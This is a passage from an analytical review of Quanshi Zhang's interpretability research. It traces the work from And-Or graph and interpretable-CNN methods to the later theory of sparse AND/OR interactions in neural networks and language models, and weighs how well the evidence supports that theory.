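In his January 2019 slides, *Deep Visual Models with Interpretable Features and Modularized Structures*, Zhang lists the conflict between interpretability and accuracy as a theme and proposes a way around it. The accurate network is unchanged, and a second network learns to reconstruct its feature maps, using filters that detect parts as far as possible. This avoids the loss of accuracy but goes back to explaining a network that has already been trained.

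### Interpretable R-CNN, capsule networks and InfoGAN

R-CNN detectors propose boxes that may contain objects and then classify each box. *Towards Interpretable R-CNN by Unfolding Latent Structures* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2017) modifies a version that divides every box into the same fixed grid. It replaces the grid with an And-Or graph of the possible ways to cut a box into rectangles. An AND node adds the scores of the two pieces of a cut, and an OR node chooses the best cut. The chosen rectangles serve as the explanation of the detection. Average precision on Pascal VOC 2012 was 78.4, against 78.3 for the original detector, so adding the explanation did not reduce accuracy. It is unclear how good the explanations are, because Wu and colleagues show examples but had no way to measure interpretability, and a rectangle that raises the score need not match a leg or a wheel. Wu and Xi Song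 published a revised version in 2019, but And-Or graphs have not become a standard part of object detectors.

In a capsule network, the vectors from lower capsules are predictions about the larger object. If several predictions match, the network strengthens the connections from those lower capsules to the higher capsule that represents the object. Repeating this a few times is supposed to assemble parts into wholes, much as an And-Or graph does. Later researchers struggled to extend the design from handwritten digits to larger images. Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, found that the hierarchy of parts does not form in the original design and that many capsules stop learning during training.

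The survey reports that InfoGAN's codes, the informative part of its input, captured the direction, hairstyle and emotion of faces and the width and rotation of chairs, as well as the properties of digits. People had to look at the pictures to find out what each code controlled.

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) proved that unlabelled data alone cannot guarantee such a result. Suppose a code has two independent, normally distributed numbers, *a* for rotation and *b* for width. The numbers (*a* + *b*)/√2 and (*a* − *b*)/√2 are also independent and have the same distribution. An adjusted generator can produce the same images from them, but each number then changes both rotation and width. The images and the mutual information that InfoGAN's training rewards are the same for both codes, so neither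 can be used to tell which code is better. A method that finds the separate factors must therefore rely on assumptions in its design or on some property of the data.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models and found that the random starting point and the settings often mattered more than the choice of method. These models were variational autoencoders, a different kind of image generator from InfoGAN, but the mathematical argument applies to both. The argument also helps justify the interpretable CNN's templates. Some such assumption is unavoidable without labels for the parts, even though the rule of one part in one place is crude.

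### Middle-to-end learning

The first of the survey's two examples of middle-to-end learning is a system that asks people questions. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Mining Object Parts from CNNs via Active Question-Answering*, started with a VGG-16 that could already recognise an animal and built a detector for one of its parts, such as the head. They left the network's weights alone and grew an And-Or graph on top of it, with four layers:

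- The head itself is an OR node, whose alternatives are different appearances of the head, such as a front view and a side view.
- Each appearance is an AND node that combines smaller patterns, such as an eye.
- Each pattern is an OR node that allows for small shifts in position.
- At the bottom are the individual units of the CNN's feature maps.

The program uses the current graph to look for the head in all the unlabelled pictures. It then estimates which picture would improve the graph most, counting the benefit for similar pictures, and prompts a person to check the detection in it. The person can reply that the detection is correct, that only the location is wrong, that both the location and the type of appearance are wrong, that this is a new type of appearance, or that the picture shows no head. If the detection is wrong or the appearance is new, the person draws a box around the head,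 which the program uses to refine an existing branch or add a new one.

The survey reports that the system matched or beat Fast R-CNN, a standard object detector at the time, with about one sixth to one third of the part annotations. This claim is fair when performance is measured by the distance between predicted and true part positions. On birds, the system's average error was 0.063 with 10 annotations, compared with 0.199 for the better Fast R-CNN version with 60. On the ILSVRC animals, the system's error with 10 annotations was slightly higher than Fast R-CNN's with 30 (0.113 compared with 0.105), but with 20 annotations it was lower.

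The results were less favourable to the new system on a stricter test, which required the predicted box to overlap well with the true one. Combined with Fast R-CNN, the system located 33.0% of parts correctly with 10 annotations and 47.2% with 20, compared with 45.7% for Fast R-CNN alone with 30.

The annotation count also leaves out some of the human work. For birds, collecting 20 part boxes took 112 questions, although confirming a correct detection is much quicker than drawing a box. The CNN had also learned from boxes around whole animals, as had the better version of Fast R-CNN.

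However, choosing birds through questions rather than at random reduced the And-Or graph's error from 0.108 to 0.043 with 20 annotations. Even without questions, the graph had a lower error than Fast R-CNN while using a third as many annotations, so the patterns already in the CNN account for much of its accuracy.

In the survey's other example, people draw boxes around a part in about three pictures. The program shows them the patterns it has linked to that part, and they delete the ones that don't belong. Both systems start from an ordinary CNN and use the And-Or graph to sort out its patterns. Neither uses the interpretable CNN, so the survey has no example of middle-to-end learning that builds on a network designed to be explainable.

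## Zhang's later call for a mathematical theory of explanation

Zhang defended the explanatory graph and the interpretable CNN mainly by their results. The graph found heads, and the CNN's filters stayed on one part. By 2020 this no longer seemed enough. In *Efforts in Pushing XAI Towards Science*, slides on explainable AI (XAI) for a tutorial at IJCAI, a large AI conference, Zhang (2020) wrote that many explanations in terms of human concepts were "still heuristic technologies, rather than science".

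One slide shows six methods, including LIME and guided backpropagation, producing conflicting heat maps for the same image. According to the slides, few methods had a theoretical foundation, they were difficult to use to improve a network, and the metrics for judging them were unconvincing. Zhang also cited the sanity checks for heat maps.

In the tutorial, Zhang also criticized existing mathematical work, warning that a proof is not equivalent to understanding. Theorems about what networks can represent often applied only to shallow or infinitely wide networks, and they did not explain how meaningful concepts emerge in deep layers.

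Zhang still kept the older methods. The slides list explanatory graphs and interpretable filters under "fine-grained" explanation, beside "strict" explanation with Shapley values. The Shapley value comes from game theory and treats the inputs as players who together produce the network's output. An input's share is the average change in output when it is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the inputs. Four axioms determine these shares. One requires the shares to add up to the whole output, and another requires equal shares for two inputs that always have the same effect. Zhang listed two open problems: what to put in place of an absent input, and how to divide a picture into players.

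### The 2025 "Personal View"

Zhou, Ren and colleagues went further in *Towards the first principles of explaining DNNs* (2025), a "Personal View" in the journal that had published the survey. Zhang proposed the idea for the article and is a corresponding expert of the journal, but took no part in the peer review.

In the article, Zhou and colleagues call first-principles explanation the next core scientific problem of explainable AI. They mean a single system of axioms and theorems that accounts for what a network has learned, how well it handles new data, how easily small changes to the input cause errors, and how all this develops during training. They consider it an open question what would count as such an explanation, and propose interactions as a candidate.

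They present the theory as an answer to critics of post-hoc explanation. Cynthia Rudin had argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. The 2018 survey had covered both approaches, and Zhang had worked on both, but the theory pursues post-hoc explanation.

### What an interaction is

To find the interactions for one image, researchers divide it into *n* inputs, such as patches, and run the network on every combination of visible and masked inputs. Masking replaces a patch with neutral values. If v(*T*) is the output when only the inputs in the set *T* are visible, the AND interaction of a set *S* is

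I(*S*) = Σ (−1)^(|*S*|−|*T*|) v(*T*), summed over all *T* ⊆ *S*

Here |*S*| is the number of inputs in *S*, which is also the order of the interaction.

Suppose a face detector scores 0 when nothing is visible, 1 for the eyes alone, 2 for the mouth alone and 5 for both. The joint effect of the eyes and mouth, which appears only when both are visible, is 5 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 2. Added to the separate effects of 1 and 2, it gives the full score of 5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, giving the eyes 2 and the mouth 3, so they don't show that part of the score needs both.

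The economist John Harsanyi used the formula in 1963 to analyse bargaining. It works badly when any one of several inputs is enough to produce a result. If a network can recognise the sky from any one of ten blue patches, for example, the formula produces 1,023 non-zero effects, some positive and some negative. Zhang's group therefore added OR interactions, which contribute when at least one of their inputs is visible, so that a single interaction can represent all ten patches.

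In a language model, the inputs are words or phrases and the output is a score for the next word. In one example from *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the words "strong" and "spatial" together raise the score for "variation" by 0.87.

### The 2026 results

*Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, August 2026) is the fullest statement of the theory so far. In it, they extracted interactions from four CNNs, from language models with up to 14 billion parameters, and from PointNet, which recognises objects from clouds of 3D points. They used ten inputs for each image or prompt and nine for each point cloud.

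A sample with ten input variables has 1,024 masked versions and 2,048 possible AND and OR effects. On average, only 10.2 to 79.1 of these effects were salient per sample, depending on the model. An effect counted as salient if it exceeded 2% of the average difference in output between a complete sample and a fully masked one. Earlier papers from the group used other cut-offs, so their counts are not directly comparable.

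Zhang and colleagues then used only the 100 strongest effects to predict the network's output for every masked version. The predictions had an R² of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always predicting the average output. The number of interactions stayed fairly stable as the models grew.

Many interactions also recurred across inputs and models. For a network that detects glasses in photographs of faces, the 100 most common interactions included 83.0% of the salient ones in a typical photograph. For motorbikes in PointNet, the figure was 68.7%. Pairs of different language models shared many interactions on the same prompt, mostly those involving one or two inputs. Lou and colleagues found that the interactions two models did not share tended to cancel each other out, which suggests that they are closer to noise. They do not explain why the models agree on the others.

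The most useful results concern overfitting, where a network learns peculiarities of its training data. The researchers trained two VGG-16 networks on separate halves of a dataset and checked which interactions appeared in both. More than 70% of the first-order effect was shared, but only about 33% of the sixth-order effect. During training, the network first strengthened low-order interactions, then added higher orders as it began to overfit. Ren, Zhang and colleagues had already proved this two-phase pattern in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024), assuming that learning resembles a gradual reduction of noise in the network's parameters. This noise at first suppresses complex interactions. Here the theory predicts the gap between training and test performance, which can be measured separately. The gap and the higher-order interactions grow at the same time,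 but this does not establish that complex interactions cause overfitting.

### Why the interactions should be few

The 2026 paper derives a limit on the number of interactions from two conditions on v̄(*k*), the average output when exactly *k* inputs are visible.

- Monotonicity: the average output rises as more inputs become visible.
- Smoothness: the rise does not speed up or slow down abruptly. Formally, |v̄(*k*+2) − 2v̄(*k*+1) + v̄(*k*)| is at most *C*/*n* for some constant *C*.

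In the face example, the averages are 0, 1.5 and 5, so monotonicity holds. The smoothness expression is 5 − 3 + 0 = 2, which equals the joint effect in this small case.

These averages restrict the net effect of all interactions of each order. A salient interaction has a strength of at least ε, so a limited total strength leaves room for only a limited number of them. The difficulty is that net effect and total strength differ. Two interactions of +3 and −2 have a net effect of 1 but a total strength of 5. The limit therefore includes a cancellation factor η, the ratio of net effect to total strength, which would be 0.2 for these two:

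*U* = *M* / (ηε)

*M* is the smallest sum of net effects that fits the averages.

Zhang and colleagues measured η rather than deriving it, and found a mean of 0.376 for language models and 0.247 for CNNs. For about 13% of the CNN samples, η was no higher than 0.1, which makes the limit at least ten times as large as *M*/ε. Calculating η also requires first extracting the interactions whose number the formula is supposed to limit. The two conditions therefore prove sparsity only for networks in which positive and negative effects do not cancel too much, although the paper's abstract reads as if the conditions alone were enough.

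An earlier proof had the same gap. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, assumed monotonicity, no interactions above a certain order, and no steep loss of confidence on masked inputs. For three language models, their proof gave an upper limit of 184 to 293 interactions, about six times the number they found. Monotonicity failed for 10% to 15% of the sentences, but even those had only 43 to 80 interactions on average. This supports the claim that interactions are sparse but weakens the explanation for it, since something other than monotonicity must keep the number low in those sentences.

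Ren and colleagues also describe cases where sparsity fails, such as a network that judges whether a string of digits contains an odd or even number of ones. The answer depends on every digit, so no small group of digits can determine it. They argue that ordinary classification is not like this.

### How much the evidence supports

Zhou and colleagues list the exact match between interactions and outputs among the properties that make interactions faithful, but the match follows from the formula. With ten inputs, there are as many AND effects (counting the empty set) as masked versions, and they would reproduce a table of random numbers just as exactly. We therefore learn about neural networks only from the small number of interactions, not from the match alone.

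That number depends partly on the method. Once OR interactions are allowed, there are twice as many effects as outputs to match, so many different combinations would fit. The 2026 method selects the combination with the smallest total strength that stays within a set tolerance, which tends to push most effects to zero. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024), also from Zhang's group, reports that its fitted interactions are sparser than those from the plain formula. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure encourages sparsity, but reply that it could still have failed to find any. Their reply is fair, because a table of random outputs would not shrink to 100 terms with an R² of 0.997.

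The choice of inputs is a more serious limitation. For images, the researchers divided an early layer's feature map into 25 blocks, selected the ten with the strongest average activation, and left the other 15 visible throughout. The interactions therefore describe how the output varies when some of those ten blocks are removed, not how the network handles the whole image. For prompts, people chose meaningful phrases by hand, which makes the interactions more likely to look meaningful too.

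The results also depend on what replaces a masked input, the problem Zhang had listed in 2020. Zhou and colleagues concede that there is still no theoretically guaranteed way to represent "no information". They describe their group's method of learning suitable values as an engineering approximation.

The closest thing to an independent test is *Learning to Understand* (2024), by Kang, Erginbas and colleagues at the University of California, mainly at Berkeley. They calculated all the AND interactions for a breast-cancer model and two language tasks, with about 20 inputs each, and needed a few thousand interactions to reach an R² close to 1. That is well under 1% of the roughly one million possible interactions, which supports sparsity, but thousands of terms are too many for anyone to read as an explanation. The number may be higher partly because the study left out OR interactions.

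The Personal View cites this work when discussing how much computation is needed, but says that most real applications are not sparse and low-order enough to benefit. This is hard to reconcile with its claim that networks generally encode few interactions. Perhaps the article means that the interactions are few enough to list but still too many to find quickly.

The Berkeley group later gave up AND interactions. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) report that the 2024 algorithm fails in practice because the AND formula amplifies noise. Ren and colleagues had noted the same weakness: the variance of random noise in the outputs is multiplied by 2^|*S*| in the interaction of a set *S*, or by 1,024 for a set of ten inputs. SPEX instead uses a Fourier transform, in which each term depends on whether the number of visible inputs in a set is odd or even. It handles about 1,000 inputs,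 and reconstructed language models' outputs up to 20% better than methods that score each input separately. *ProxySPEX* (2025), a follow-up, cites further evidence that transformers are sparse in Fourier terms.

So sparsity seems to be a property of many trained networks, not an accident of one group's procedure. But the same evidence weakens the claim that AND and OR interactions are the network's own basic patterns, since a different set of terms also gives a short description. Zhang and colleagues partly accept this, writing that other representations are possible and that theirs is "not fully equivalent" to the function the network computes. Zhou and colleagues add that a network need not contain the AND-OR logic in any particular neurons. Two networks with the same outputs would have the same interactions even if they worked differently inside.

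### Compared with the 2018 survey

The survey explains a network in terms of its filters or the individual patterns mixed in a filter, while the later theory uses interactions, each of which is a set of inputs with a numerical value. Zhang and colleagues stress that an interaction belongs to the whole network, and they contrast their approach with Network Dissection, the source of one of the survey's two metrics.

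A drawback of this change is that interactions between patches don't show which features within a region matter. Deng (2025), who works with Zhang on interactions, made the same complaint about heat maps in the talk *Unified Explanation of DNN Inference Logic & Representation*. Interactions could probably reveal that the lipstick classifier relies on the eyes, because the eyes would have a large effect on the score, but they would not show whether it relies on eye shadow or on the shape of the eyes. Researchers can at least examine a filter for that distinction.

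The standard of success changed as well. In 2018, a good explanation had parts that people could recognise, or filters that consistently responded to the same part of an animal. The later papers require explanations to satisfy axioms and closely match the network's output. This is an improvement in one respect, because a filter can have a clear meaning and still contribute little to the prediction. But R² does not measure whether anyone understands the result. In another of Lou and colleagues' examples, an OR interaction between "fly" and "airspace" lowers the score for the next word "rules" by 0.53. It is hard to see why, and the 2026 paper acknowledges that the phrases networks learn may differ from human intuition. Zhang's 2020 warning about proof and understanding applies here too.

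The survey covered CNNs for images, while the interaction formula works for any network with a single-number output. It needs only the inputs and outputs, so the spread of transformers has not made it obsolete. In practice, the formula can handle only a small number of inputs because each additional one doubles the number of runs, from 1,024 for ten inputs to about 33 million for all 25 blocks of an image. When the researchers tested their two conditions on CNNs, they had to merge the 25 blocks into 13. An explanatory graph, by contrast, covers the feature maps of the whole picture.

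Much of the older programme reappears under new terms. Zhang and Zhu compared the explanatory graph to a dictionary because each image triggers only a few of its patterns and many images share each pattern. The 2026 paper makes the same two claims about interactions, and again uses a "dictionary" to test them. The AND and OR interactions also resemble the earlier And-Or graphs, but those graphs are hierarchical, while the interactions are simply added together.

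In 2018, Zhang and Zhu wrote that very few studies had discussed how to evaluate interpretability and that finding a promising metric was still a big challenge. The tutorial repeated this complaint two years later. The theory provides a way to measure how faithfully an explanation reproduces the network, but no better metric for whether a person can make sense of it, which was the survey's original question.

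### From middle-to-end to communicative learning

In the survey's abstract, Zhang and Zhu hoped for "learning via human-computer communications at the semantic level", and in the conclusion they predicted that middle-to-end learning would remain fundamental. Zhang later dropped the term "middle-to-end learning" but kept the idea. The 2020 tutorial lists "communicative learning at the semantic level" among the aims of explanation. In 2026, communicative learning means inspecting a network's logic and adjusting it directly, pattern by pattern, to complement end-to-end training, which was also the purpose of middle-to-end learning.

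Practice has lagged behind the theory. In 2018 there were two working systems, in which people answered questions about animal parts or deleted patterns that did not belong. The 2026 paper presents communicative learning as a possibility but does not train a network that way. Deleting an interaction is also harder than deleting a pattern linked to known units, because no particular neurons contain the interaction.

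It is also unclear how to train a network towards better interactions. Zhang reported in 2020 that suppressing interactions, then defined for pairs of inputs, helped networks generalise. The Personal View is more cautious, describing how to use the theory to improve performance as an open problem and warning that penalising high-order interactions should in theory make training unstable.

Lou and colleagues argue that people check their reasoning by talking to one another, while language models have no similar way to compare their internal patterns. They propose shared interactions as a starting point for such a comparison, but describe their work as preliminary and do not yet use it to correct a model.
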